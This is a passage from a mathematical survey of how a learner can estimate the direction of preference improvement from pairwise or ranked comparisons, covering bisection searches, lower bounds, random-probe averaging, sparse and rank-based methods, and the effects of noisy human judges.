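|⟨n, y⟩| ≤ h/(2r) + π/2^(T+2),

where r is the radius of the two balls that touch the level set at x. The first term comes from the finite probe and the second from stopping the bisection.

To find all d − 1 tangent directions, the learner starts with the plane of the first two axes. It finds the tangent direction y₁ in that plane and keeps it, along with the vector v₂ perpendicular to y₁ in the same plane. The next plane contains v₂ and the third axis, and yields y₂ and v₃. The learner continues until it has used every axis. The last vector, v_d, is perpendicular to all the tangent directions, and the learner uses one final comparison to choose between v_d and −v_d.

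For the gradient (5, 3, −1), the search in the first plane finds the tangent direction (3, −5, 0)/√34 and so gives v₂ = (5, 3, 0)/√34, apart from small bisection errors. This is the agent's preferred direction when its third setting is held fixed. In the plane of v₂ and the third axis, the slopes are √34 and −1, so the second search gives the full preferred direction, v₃ = (5, 3, −1)/√35. Each new plane adds one component of the gradient. Because the search is over angles, it doesn't matter which component is largest.

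*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) describes an earlier method of this kind for learning a linear classifier. The method also runs d − 1 two-dimensional searches, each replacing two vectors with one, until one remains. If every search is accurate to within ε, the final error is at most 5(d − 1)ε. In Scheinberg and Xiong's construction, the tangent directions are perpendicular to one another, so the search errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the final error grows only as √(d − 1).

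For a target ε, Scheinberg and Xiong need at most

(d − 1)·⌈log₂(51√(d − 1)/ε)⌉ + 1

comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up. In 100 dimensions this is 1,189 for ε = 0.2 and 1,585 for ε = 0.01. Both figures are higher than the averages that Tao and colleagues measured, by 28 and 20 percent. But they are upper limits, and the guarantee holds for every draw of the random frame instead of two draws in three. The formula still contains log d, because each bisection starts from a quarter of the circle and must reach an accuracy of order ε/√d. The price is modest: half of log₂ d per dimension, which is 3.3 comparisons at d = 100 and 10 at d = 1,000,000.

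Scheinberg and Xiong also try to keep the probe as long as possible. Their method allows a probe length h of up to εr/(8√(d − 1)), which is 0.0025 for r = 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.2. For m = L = 1, where m is the minimum slope, both versions of the ratio search use probes of 0.0001. The two versions happen to agree at d = 100, but in higher dimensions the original needs shorter probes because its h shrinks as d^(−3/2), while its successor's shrinks as d^(−1/2).

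A learner who does not know r can also halve h as in the previous section, under the same convexity condition. In the same example, a learner starting from h = r then needs at most 1,872 comparisons with 99 percent probability. Starting from a probe a thousand times longer adds 20 to this limit.

### Why d log(1/ε) comparisons are necessary

No method can improve on this order of growth, even for a linear objective f(x) = ⟨c, x⟩, where c is a unit vector. The preferred direction is then c everywhere, and comparing x with y gives the sign of ⟨c, y − x⟩, however far apart they are. The proof compares the number of clearly different directions with the number of possible sequences of answers.

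Choose unit vectors one after another, each more than 2ε away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point on the sphere is then within 2ε of a chosen vector, since otherwise it could join them. In other words, the caps of radius 2ε around the chosen vectors cover the sphere. A cap is a patch of d − 1 dimensions, so its area shrinks as the power d − 1 of its radius. More precisely, a cap of radius ρ ≤ 1 covers at most ρ^(d−1)/2 of the sphere. If N is the number of chosen vectors, then for ε ≤ 1/2

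N ≥ 2·(1/(2ε))^(d−1).

An estimate within ε of one chosen vector cannot be within ε of another, because the two are more than 2ε apart. A learner who always succeeds must therefore return N different estimates for the N objectives. If the learner is deterministic, its estimate depends only on the answers, and t answers of one bit each can form at most 2^t sequences. Hence 2^t ≥ N, or

t ≥ 1 + (d − 1)·log₂(1/(2ε)).

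Randomising the learner lowers the bound by less than one comparison. If a randomised learner succeeds with probability 2/3 on every objective, then for some fixed outcome of its coin tosses it must succeed on at least two thirds of the N objectives, so 2^t ≥ 2N/3.

A small change to the argument removes the factor 2 inside the logarithm. After t comparisons, a deterministic learner has at most 2^t possible estimates, and each is acceptable only for the cap of directions within ε of it. These caps must cover the sphere, so t ≥ 1 + (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε). In 100 dimensions, that means at least 231 comparisons for ε = 0.2 and 659 for ε = 0.01. Tao and colleagues measured 926 and 1,321 for their method. At ε = 0.2, however, its largest error in 100 trials was only 0.0081. Any method that guarantees this accuracy needs at least 689 comparisons, which is much closer to the 926 measured.

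Tao and colleagues prove their lower bound by counting separated directions. They allow ties as a third answer, which changes only the constant. Scheinberg and Xiong imagine an oracle that always gives the answer that leaves the larger part of the sphere. After t answers, at least a fraction 2^(−t) of the sphere remains. Unless t is large enough, this region contains two directions too far apart for one estimate to be close to both.

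Chen and colleagues note that the upper bound for the perpendicular-directions method, of order d log(d/ε), matches the lower bound up to a constant factor when ε is at most 1/d. In that range, log(d/ε) is at most twice log(1/ε). For larger ε, the ratio search with a random frame is the only method described here that matches the lower bound. Richtárik and Mahran's optimisation method needs a new direction at every iteration. Its total number of queries also includes the factor log d, but is still within logarithmic factors of the best possible over a wide range of accuracies. According to Tao and colleagues, a quantum computer that can submit many pairs to the oracle in superposition needs only order log(d/ε) queries.

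## Averaging the answers to random probes

The searches in the previous section choose each question in the light of earlier answers. A learner can also fix all its questions in advance. It draws m unit vectors u₁, …, u_m at random, uniformly over all directions, and compares x with each probe x + huᵢ. Let yᵢ be +1 if the probe is better than x and −1 if it is worse. The estimate is the average

a = (y₁u₁ + … + y_m u_m)/m,

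scaled to length 1. A probe that improves utility pulls the average towards its own direction, and a probe that lowers utility pushes the average away.

### Why the average points along the gradient

Assume for now that the answers are exact and h is so short that yᵢ is the sign of the slope along uᵢ. Write a random probe as u = t·n + w, where n is the preferred direction, t = ⟨n, u⟩, and w is the sideways part, perpendicular to n. The answer is the sign of t, so the probe contributes

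sign(t)·u = |t|·n + sign(t)·w.

For any given t, the sideways part is as likely to be w as −w, so it averages to zero. Only the first term remains. In high dimension, t behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d, whose absolute value has mean √(2/π)/√d. The expected contribution of one probe is therefore

√(2/(πd)) · n.

The average points along n, but its expected length is only 0.08 in 100 dimensions, because a random probe is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

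With finitely many answers, the sideways parts do not cancel completely. Each has a length close to 1 and a random direction, so their average has a length of about 1/√m. Dividing this by the length along n gives the error of the estimated direction:

ε ≈ √(πd/(2m)), or m ≈ πd/(2ε²).

For d = 100, averaging needs about 3,900 comparisons to reach ε = 0.2 and 1.6 million to reach ε = 0.01. Tao and colleagues' ratio search used 926 and 1,321 on average for the same targets. Halving the error adds about one comparison per dimension to that search, but it quadruples the number needed for averaging.

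Part of this difference comes from fixing the questions. For a linear objective, each answer shows on which side of a plane through the origin n lies. By a standard count, m such planes cut the sphere into at most 2(e(m − 1)/(d − 1))^(d−1) regions, far fewer than the 2^m sequences of answers that adaptive questions allow. The learner can return only one estimate per region, and the covering argument in the previous section requires at least 2(1/ε)^(d−1) estimates. Any fixed set of questions therefore needs

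m ≥ 1 + (d − 1)/(eε),

which in 100 dimensions is about 180 for ε = 0.2 and 3,600 for ε = 0.01. The second figure is already nearly three times what the ratio search used. The much larger step from 3,600 to 1.6 million has more to do with the averaging, which can return a direction that contradicts some of the answers. A learner could look for a direction that agrees with all of them, but after one wrong answer there may be no such direction.

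Drawing the probes in random frames improves the estimate with little extra effort. The previous section showed that the signed average of d perpendicular probes is typically 37 degrees from n, whereas d independent probes leave an error of about 51 degrees. Averaging over several frames reduces the number of answers needed from 1.57d/ε² to 0.57d/ε², or about 1,430 answers for d = 100 and ε = 0.2. The number still grows as 1/ε².

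### Parallel questions, wrong answers and longer probes

Because no question depends on an earlier answer, the learner can ask them all at once, using different judges or computers. This saves less time over the ratio search than over the search for perpendicular directions. The ratio search can run its bisections for different axes in parallel, so it needs only about ten rounds of questions at ε = 0.2, while the search for perpendicular directions has to finish one plane before it starts the next.

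Averaging also copes well with mistakes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, whatever the probe. The expected contribution of a probe becomes

(2p − 1)·√(2/(πd)) · n.

Wrong answers shorten the average without changing its direction, and the noise perpendicular to it stays the same. If each answer is correct with probability p, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)², which is 6.25 for p = 0.7. Reaching an error of 0.2 in 100 dimensions then takes about 24,500 answers. However, more answers always improve the estimate, whereas a plain bisection cannot recover from an early mistake.

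Some systematic mistakes are also harmless. Suppose a listener sometimes stops paying attention and picks the second sample, which is always the probe. Each of those answers is +1 and contributes u, which averages to zero over random directions. But errors that depend on the probe's direction can bias the average. If a listener fails to notice changes in treble, for example, the average turns towards bass.

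The probe can also be much longer than in the bisection methods, which helps when judges miss small differences. Curvature near a maximum lowers utility at x + hu and x − hu by about the same amount. When this drop outweighs the effect of the slope, both probes are worse than x, and their contributions, −u and +u, cancel. The two answers then add nothing to the estimate, but they do not reverse it. If the objective curves much more along some directions than others, answers cancel more often along those directions, and the average can turn a little. With a minimum slope of 1, L = 1 and d = 100, *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) uses a probe distance of 0.1. The ratio search needs 0.0001 in the same setting for ε = 0.2.

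### Gradients with few large entries

Plain averaging spends most of its answers on suppressing noise in all d coordinates. If only a few settings matter at x, the learner can exploit this without knowing which ones they are. The idea comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal with few large entries from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. In 2008 Petros Boufounos and Richard Baraniuk introduced a one-bit version, which keeps only the sign of each measurement. Cai and colleagues noticed that a comparison is such a measurement, since yᵢ is approximately the sign of ⟨uᵢ, ∇f(x)⟩. They estimate the preferred direction by solving

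maximise y₁⟨u₁, v⟩ + … + y_m⟨u_m, v⟩ subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖v‖₁ ≤ √s.

‖v‖₂ is the Euclidean length of v, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without the second constraint, the solution is the signed average scaled to length 1. Adding that constraint moves every coordinate of the average towards zero by the same amount, sets those that would cross zero to zero, and rescales the rest. This removes small coordinates, which are mostly noise.

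The number s measures how many entries matter. A unit vector with s non-zero entries satisfies ‖v‖₁ ≤ √s, with equality when those entries have the same absolute value. A vector with a few large entries and many tiny ones can also satisfy this bound.

The number of answers needed depends mainly on s, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose n has s entries of size 1/√s and the rest are zero. In the average, each of those s coordinates has a mean of √(2/(πds)), and every coordinate has noise of about 1/√(dm). The ratio of signal to noise is √(2m/(πs)), which does not depend on d. The largest of d noise terms is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one, so the nonzero entries exceed the noise once m is greater than roughly πs ln d. For d = 500 and s = 20, this is about 390 answers.

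If each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ₀, then according to Cai and colleagues' theorem

m of order s·log(2d/s) / (δ₀²ε⁴)

is enough for a direction error of ε. The dimension enters only through the logarithm, but the accuracy enters as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². The fourth power cannot always be a true cost. At s = d the second constraint excludes nothing, so the method is plain averaging, which needs only 1/ε².

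For an agent who maximises, the theorem assumes that the objective is smooth and concave, and that its shortfall from the maximum grows at least quadratically with distance from the nearest maximum. The gradient must satisfy ‖∇f(x)‖₁ ≤ √s‖∇f(x)‖₂ at every x, and its length must not fall below a minimum slope. The comparisons must have bounded error, with a reliability that does not depend on the utility gap. The proof also assumes that at least half of all random probes have an absolute slope of ‖∇f(x)‖/√d or more. This is true for d = 2, but the share is 42 percent for d = 3 and approaches 32 percent in high dimension. Correcting the share weakens the theorem's constant but does not change its form.

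Sparsity is the most demanding of these conditions, and it depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the settings can make a sparse gradient dense without changing the agent's preferences. A gradient in a random direction has s of about 0.64d, so there is almost no sparsity to exploit.

### Tests of the sparse method

Cai and colleagues use the estimator in an optimisation method, SCOBO (Sparsity-aware Comparison-Based Optimization). They tested it on two functions of 500 variables, each with s = 20. In one, the same 20 variables always matter. The other is the sum of the squares of the 20 largest entries, so the relevant variables change as the search moves. They tested each function with two kinds of noisy oracle, one of which was right 80 percent of the time on every pair.

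Each direction took 20s·log(2d/s) comparisons, or about 1,565. According to the error formula, the plain average of that many answers at 80 percent reliability would be about 50 degrees from the true direction. If the learner knew the 20 relevant coordinates and averaged only those, the error would be about 13 degrees. The sparse method is meant to get close to 13 degrees without knowing which coordinates are relevant.

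SCOBO converged in all four tests. SignOPT, an earlier method that uses the plain signed average, progressed slightly faster at first on the function with fixed variables but ended less accurate, and it failed on the other function. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because SignOPT used 200 probes per direction, as its inventors recommend. With that many probes in 500 dimensions, plain averaging is more than 60 degrees off even with exact answers. The coordinate search of Jamieson and colleagues worked with the oracle that errs mostly near ties, but failed when one answer in five was wrong regardless of the gap. Cai and colleagues attribute this failure to its line search, which relied on single comparisons.

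They also trained controllers for three simulated robots with 16, 22 and 102 adjustable parameters, using only 10, 26 and 100 comparisons per direction, respectively. The objectives were far from concave and had no obvious sparse structure, yet all three robots passed the benchmark's reward threshold. Plain averaging of so few answers leaves an error of roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so quite poor direction estimates were good enough for steady improvement.

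For the largest robot, Cai and colleagues report that SCOBO used about 400,000 bits of feedback, against 3.2 million for two established reinforcement learning methods. They count each numerical reward as 32 bits, so those methods received about 100,000 rewards. If a comparison takes as much effort to obtain as a reward, SCOBO's feedback took four times as much effort to collect.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same recovery problem to the parameters of language models. A later section covers this work.

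### Ranking several probes at once

A judge who looks at five options can often put them in order, which tells the learner more than one comparison does. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, study a judge who sees N probes and returns the best k in order. The ranking settles every pair that includes at least one of those k probes, which makes

kN − k(k + 1)/2

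pairs. The best of five gives 4 pairs, and a full ranking of five gives all 10.

ZO-RankSGD draws probes x + hξᵢ, where the coordinates of each ξᵢ are independent standard normal variables. It averages the vectors ξ_better − ξ_worse over all pairs whose order is known. With two probes, this is the signed average again, except that the learner compares two random points with each other instead of one with x. In a full ranking of N probes, the probe in place j gets a weight proportional to N + 1 − 2j. For five probes, the weights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, each divided by 10.

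Ten pairs from one ranking give less information than ten separate comparisons. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so that third pair adds no information. The pairs also share probes. If A ranks first, the part of A perpendicular to the preferred direction enters all of A's pairs with the same sign, so averaging those pairs cannot remove it.

For a nearly linear objective, one can work out how much this matters. In a full ranking, the component of the estimate along n has the same mean for every N, 2/√π. The noise in each sideways coordinate has variance 4(N + 1)/(3N(N − 1)). For two probes this variance is 2, so a full ranking of N probes reduces the noise as much as

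3N(N − 1) / (2(N + 1))

independent comparisons would. The table also includes partial rankings, for which the same calculation uses the expected values of ordered normal variables.

| What the judge returns | Pairs | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Best of 5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Best 3 of 5, in order | 9 | 4.7 |
| All 5, in order | 10 | 5.0 |
| All 10, in order | 45 | 12.3 |
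| Best of 100 | 99 | 10.0 |

The last two rows agree with an experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which ranking all of 10 probes gave faster progress than picking the best of 100, despite producing fewer than half as many pairs. Their variance bound has a term that accounts for this, because it shrinks only as 1/k, however many probes the judge sees. When the judge names only the winner of a large group, the estimate is nearly the same as the winning probe and keeps its full sideways part.

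Tang and colleagues also repeated the three robot tasks with rankings of five points. As they expected, rankings did better than SCOBO with 4 independent comparisons, which also involve five points, and worse than SCOBO with 10. The table's value of 5 is near the lower end of this range.

On two test functions in 100 dimensions, ZO-RankSGD did better than SCOBO and about as well as a method that uses the function values. Tang and colleagues had removed SCOBO's sparsity constraint because it worsened performance on these functions, so they were in effect comparing ZO-RankSGD with plain averaging.

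Rankings save effort when the options take a lot of work to produce, as with a long robot simulation, because ranking ten options takes ten runs and is equivalent to 12.3 comparisons. If the judge can only compare two options at a time, sorting ten can take 22 comparisons, and the learner would do better to use those on fresh random pairs. Tang and colleagues leave the best N and k for human judges as an open question.

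### Improving images by ranking them

Tang and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. The program starts from random numbers, and with a suitable sampling procedure these numbers fully determine the image. The learner varied 576 of them without changing the program, starting from the best of several random images.

The rounds alternated between two kinds of question. In the first, the person saw six variations of the current image and ranked as many of the best as they liked, and the learner turned the ranking into a direction. In the second, the person chose the best from a set that contained the current image, the winner of the previous round and images at several distances along the estimated direction. If the current image won, the learner collected another ranking at the same point and averaged it with the earlier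 ones. The probe distance was 0.1, which was short but long enough for a person to see a difference.

After 10 to 20 rounds, the published examples show more accurate fingers and eyes, and in one case a glass of orange juice that was in the description but missing from the first image. For comparison, Tang and colleagues ranked images for 50 rounds using a model called CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its description. The resulting images were sometimes worse than the originals.

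The evidence for the human-guided method is weak, because Tang and colleagues did the ranking themselves and present selected examples without independent raters. It is also unclear how much the estimated directions contributed. A full ranking of six is equivalent to 6.4 comparisons, so in 576 dimensions the estimate is about 85 degrees from the preferred direction. The cosine between them is about 0.08, only twice the typical size for a random direction. The person could also keep the best variation in every second round, which would produce improvement without any direction estimate. The examples do not include a run that used only this selection, which would have separated the two effects.

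### Rank-based evolution strategies

Evolution strategies have used rankings for decades. They sample trial points around the current point, rank them, and move towards the better ones. The best-known evolution strategy, CMA-ES, also adapts the shape of the sampling distribution to the successful trials. Until recently, theoretical work on these methods mostly covered their long-run behaviour and did not establish how many trials they need to reach a given accuracy.

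*Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithms on Smooth Functions* (Ye, 2025) describes a simplified strategy. The learner ranks N random probes, subtracts the average of the worst quarter from the average of the best quarter, and moves in the resulting direction. Ye finds that this method is almost twice as fast as using the best quarter alone.

The calculation behind the earlier table supports this. For a nearly linear objective with d = 100, a single large batch gives a direction error of 0.2 with the following numbers of probes.

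| How the learner combines the probes | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| Weight each probe by its change in utility | 2,500 |
| Full ranking, weights of ZO-RankSGD | 2,620 |
| Best quarter minus worst quarter | 3,090 |
| Compare each probe with x | 3,930 |
| Best quarter only | 6,190 |

A large ranking is almost as good as the utility values themselves if the learner only averages. But averaging doesn't make full use of the values. On a linear objective, a learner who saw exact values at 101 suitable points could solve for the gradient exactly.

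Ye's main result concerns a whole optimisation run. Suppose f is smooth with constant L and curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. To bring the optimality gap below η with probability 1 − δ, the strategy needs a number of probes of order

(dL/μ) · log(dL/(μδ)) · log(1/η),

apart from a factor that grows even more slowly. The corresponding bound for methods that see function values is (dL/μ)·log(1/η), so the price of using rankings is one logarithm.

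Two features of the proof weaken this conclusion. Its step length depends on slopes and utility differences that can't be determined from a ranking, so a learner that has only rankings could not run the algorithm as analysed. The proof also assumes that, with high probability, the top quarter of a sample of standard normal variables lies above 2. The upper quartile is actually 0.67, and only about 2 percent of draws exceed 2. A smaller threshold should fix the proof but would make the constants worse, so the order of growth is more credible than any specific number.

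A follow-up, *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm on Stochastic Smooth* (Ye, 2025), covers objectives that vary at random from round to round, for instance because each round uses a different sample of data. All probes in a round use the same random version of the objective, and the aim is to maximise the mean over versions. If G² bounds the mean squared length of the random gradients, the number of probes is of order dLG²/(μ²η), the same as for methods that use the objective's values.

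The paper also wrongly criticises ZO-RankSGD for building a graph of all settled pairs, which takes order dN² computation per round. Tang and colleagues' own appendix gives the weights by rank, so the learner needs only one weighted sum of the N probes.

The step length is again the problem. Ye makes each round's step proportional to the length of that round's random gradient, which can't be determined from rankings. Without this factor, a version of the objective with a tiny gradient would move the learner as far as one with a large gradient, and the steps would follow the average of the preferred directions instead of the gradient of the average objective.

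## How noise sets the price of a direction

When a judge's answers are exact, the learner can shorten the probe without needing more comparisons. If the judge errs more often on close pairs, short probes require many more comparisons because each answer is nearly random. A longer probe gives more reliable answers, but the difference in utility then depends on the objective's curvature as well as its slope at x.

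Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge has link slope γ = 1/4, and utility rises along the probe at a rate of 1. At h = 0.01, the probe wins 50.25 percent of comparisons. If each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1, the expected answer is 0.005. The average of n answers has a standard error of about 1/√n, so the learner needs about 40,000 answers before the signal equals one standard error. At h = 0.5, the probe wins 62 percent of comparisons, and about 17 answers are enough.

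The last column of the table shows the drawback of long probes. It is calculated for an objective that is also curved, so a step of length h changes utility by h − h²/2. The learner ignores the curvature and infers the slope by dividing the long-run average answer by 2γh.

| Probe distance h | Probe wins (no bend) | Answers needed (no bend) | Inferred slope with the bend (true slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
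| 0.01 | 50.25% | 40,000 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 17 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5 | 0.49 |

More answers reduce the noise, but they do nothing about the error in the last column.

### Repairing answers by majority vote

Bounded-error judges are easier to handle because their reliability is at least p even on close pairs and the probe can stay short. The learner can run any of the bisection methods, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer.

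Richtárik and Mahran calculate how many repeats this takes. Suppose the method asks at most N questions, and the learner wants every vote to come out right with probability 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the majority of r independent answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2r(p − 1/2)²). If this is no more than δ/N, the chance of any wrong vote in the whole run is at most δ. The learner therefore takes the smallest odd number r that satisfies

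r ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

In 100 dimensions, the search for perpendicular directions needs at most 1,189 questions to reach a direction error of 0.2. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 127 answers per question, or about 151,000 in total. The inequality is somewhat loose, and an exact binomial calculation gives 89 instead of 127. Even then, the plain average of random probes needs far fewer answers from the same judge, about 24,500. For an error of 0.01, however, the search with voting needs about 208,000 answers and the average needs 9.8 million, so voting is the better choice when the learner wants high accuracy.

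The formula requires a value for p, but Jamieson and colleagues use a routine that doesn't. It collects answers in batches that double in size and stops once one option leads by more than chance would plausibly produce, so closer pairs take more answers.

With a smooth judge, however, no fixed number of repeats is enough for every pair. The ratio search in 100 dimensions uses a probe of 0.0001, and along a typical axis the slope is a tenth of the gradient's length. For a gradient of length 1 and γ = 1/4, the better option then wins 50.00025 percent of the time. A majority vote would need more than 200 billion answers to be right 99 times in 100.

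Jamieson and colleagues avoid this problem in their line search by running two votes in parallel, each comparing the current point with a different point on the line. If the objective curves downwards at some minimum rate, three equally spaced points cannot all have nearly the same utility, so at least one of the pairs differs noticeably. The learner acts on whichever vote finishes first.

### When people repeat their mistakes

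A majority vote helps only if the answers are independent. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies a judge who, after ranking a pair wrongly once, gives the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the question then gives no new information, and Richtárik and Mahran exclude such errors from their guarantee.

A learner can still make progress despite persistent errors if the errors on different pairs are independent. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007) proves that a learner who may ask about each pair only once can sort n items with on the order of n log n comparisons so that, with high probability, every item is within about log n places of its true position. Similarly, a learner estimating a direction should ask about new pairs instead of repeating old ones. Averaging over random probes does this automatically because no two probes are the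 same, but a person may well make related mistakes on similar pairs.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 cases. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases, the gap could be chance. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as a disagreement, so outright reversals may have been rarer than 32 percent.

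These rates translate roughly into the models used here. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability q, independently each time, two of their answers to the same comparison agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 68 percent therefore corresponds to q = 0.8.

In other experiments, people chose more consistently. In *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, people who saw each pair of options four times made the same choice every time for 75 percent of pairs, and they were more consistent when the expected rewards differed more. In *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, participants judged each of 66 product pairs seven times and changed their choice more than twice on only 9 percent of pairs. According to *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, consistency rises with strength of preference in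 a wide variety of tasks, and people take longer to decide when options are close. These results favour smooth comparison over a fixed error rate.

*Experience and rationality under risk* reports a result that fits less well. The experiment located each person's point of indifference and then repeated a choice very close to it. If choice probabilities changed smoothly with the difference between the options, people would repeat their earlier choice only slightly more than half the time, but they did so in 71 percent of cases. Perhaps the options were less evenly matched than they seemed, or people remembered their answers, or some lasting habit favoured one kind of option. Repeating the choice is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A persistent mistake raises agreement just as a real preference does, so a retest measures consistency but provides little evidence of accuracy.

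Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that inconsistency can also shift ratings in one direction. They studied ratings from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Averaging more ratings would not remove such a bias. The evidence for it is indirect, however, because random noise on a bounded scale pulls average ratings towards the middle. If most prompts were near the harmful end, noisy raters would look lenient without any bias.

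Lapses of attention are less of a problem. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes them from noise in a person's estimates of the options, which matters most when the estimates are close. If a smooth judge stops paying attention with probability λ and tosses a coin instead, the chance of preferring y to x becomes 1/2 + (1 − λ)Φ(f(y) − f(x)). The judge is still smooth, but the link slope falls from γ to (1 − λ)γ.

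### The comparison gradient

Voting treats noise as a defect to remove. Chen and colleagues instead use the information in how often a smooth judge gives each answer. Hold x fixed and let y vary. The probability that the judge prefers y to x is then a function of y, equal to 1/2 at y = x. The comparison gradient is the gradient of this function at that point:

G(x) = ∇_y P(y preferred to x), evaluated at y = x.

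By the chain rule, the gradient at a general y is Φ′(f(y) − f(x))·∇f(y). At y = x the first factor is Φ′(0), the link slope, so

G(x) = γ∇f(x).

In the hearing-aid example, with gradient (3, 4) and γ = 1/4, the comparison gradient is (0.75, 1), with length 1.25. A change of 0.1 decibels in the preferred direction raises the new setting's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 62 percent.

An exact or bounded-error judge has no comparison gradient wherever the slope of f is non-zero, because the probability that y wins jumps from 1/2 to at least p as soon as y is better than x. With a smooth judge, the length of G(x) also measures how much improvement is possible nearby. If this length is at most ε, no point at a short distance h from x wins with probability much above 1/2 + εh. Chen and colleagues call such an x ε-stationary with respect to comparisons. The definition depends only on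 the judge's answers, so a learner can check it without choosing a particular f.

### Estimating the comparison gradient

The estimator is the signed average of random probes from the previous section, except that its length now matters. For m random unit vectors uᵢ with answers yᵢ = ±1, it is

ĝ = d/(2hm) · (y₁u₁ + … + y_m u_m).

The average answer for a given direction u is 2Φ(f(x + hu) − f(x)), or about 2h⟨G(x), u⟩ when h is small. Multiplying this by u and averaging over all directions gives 2hG(x)/d, and multiplying that by d/(2h) gives G(x). The learner doesn't need to know Φ or γ.

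For any h, Chen and colleagues show that the expected value of ĝ is the average gradient of the winning probability over a ball of radius h around x. The bias is therefore small when this gradient varies little within the ball. If ∇f changes by at most L per unit of distance, their argument bounds the bias for unit probes by

γLh,

plus terms of order h² and higher. Some of these arise because the link function flattens out for larger differences in utility.

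The variance is simpler. Every answer contributes a vector of length d/(2h), whether the probe wins or loses. The mean squared distance of ĝ from its own expected value is therefore at most

d²/(4h²m).

To leading order, the mean squared error is at most the sum of the squared bias and the variance:

γ²L²h² + d²/(4h²m).

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Their product does not depend on h, so the sum is smallest when they are equal, at h² = d/(2γL√m), where it is γLd/√m. Setting this equal to ε² gives

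m = γ²L²d²/ε⁴, with h = ε/(√2·γL).

To halve ε, the learner must also halve the probe distance. The shorter probe halves the signal in each answer, which quadruples the number of answers needed. The smaller ε quadruples that number again, so the learner needs sixteen times as many answers in total.

Smoother curvature makes this cheaper. On opposite sides of x, constant curvature changes the gradient by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel in the average over the ball. The term of order h survives only where the curvature can change abruptly, for example if the objective is straight on one side of x and bends on the other. If the curvature itself changes at a bounded rate, the bias is at most ch² for some constant c, plus higher terms. The same minimisation then gives

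m ≈ 0.65·c·d²/ε³,

with h proportional to √ε. Halving ε now multiplies the number of answers by eight.

In these formulas ε is the error in the comparison gradient, whereas elsewhere it is the error in a direction of length 1. To get the direction error, divide by the length of G(x), which is γ‖∇f(x)‖. For a fixed direction error, the first formula for m is therefore proportional to

L²d² / (γ²‖∇f(x)‖⁴).

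Halving the slope of a judge's link function quadruples the number of answers needed to estimate a direction. Halving the length of the gradient multiplies that number by sixteen, so estimating a direction takes very many answers near a maximum, where the gradient is small. If the answers are exact, a shorter gradient only requires a shorter probe.

The table shows how many comparisons it takes to estimate a direction with an error of 0.2 in 100 dimensions, for a gradient of length 1 and L = 1. The smooth judge has γ = 1/4.

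| Judge | Method | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Ratio search (measured average) | 926 |
| Exact | Averaging, very short probes | 3,900 |
| Right 70% of the time on every pair | Averaging, very short probes | 24,500 |
| Smooth, evenly curved bowl | Averaging, h = 1.4 | 810,000 |
| Smooth, any objective with L = 1 | Averaging, h = 0.14 | 100 million |

The bowl curves equally in all directions, and its best probe is surprisingly long. At h = 1.4, curvature lowers utility by 0.98, while a typical probe gains or loses only 0.14 from the slope. Almost every probe is therefore worse than x, so an exact judge would reject nearly all of them and reveal almost nothing about the direction. The smooth judge still prefers the probe about 30 percent of the time when it leans towards the preferred direction and 25 percent when it leans away. Noise makes the answers more informative at this distance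 because the learner can recover the direction from this difference.

*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) contains the same trade-off in a related analysis. Its bound on the slope remaining after a series of steps has one term that grows with the probe distance and another that consists of noise divided by that distance. The bound also has a floor that no number of steps removes, because the proof treats the noise as if it always worked against the learner. When independent noise is added to each utility, as in Thurstone's model, much of it cancels in the average, and more answers reduce the error further.

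### Why better questions cannot remove the d²

The random probes explain one factor of d, because the change in utility along a typical probe shrinks as 1/√d. An exact judge still gives the right sign, but a smooth judge's answers become closer to random. Measuring the coordinates one at a time instead takes the same total number of answers. Each of the d components must be accurate to about ε/√d, which takes about d/(h²ε²) answers, so all of them together take about d²/(h²ε²).

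Chen and colleagues prove that no method does better in general, even one that knows Φ and chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. Their proof uses a family of objectives that are easy to confuse:

f_θ(z) = ⟨θ, z − x⟩ / (1 + ‖z − x‖²/ρ²).

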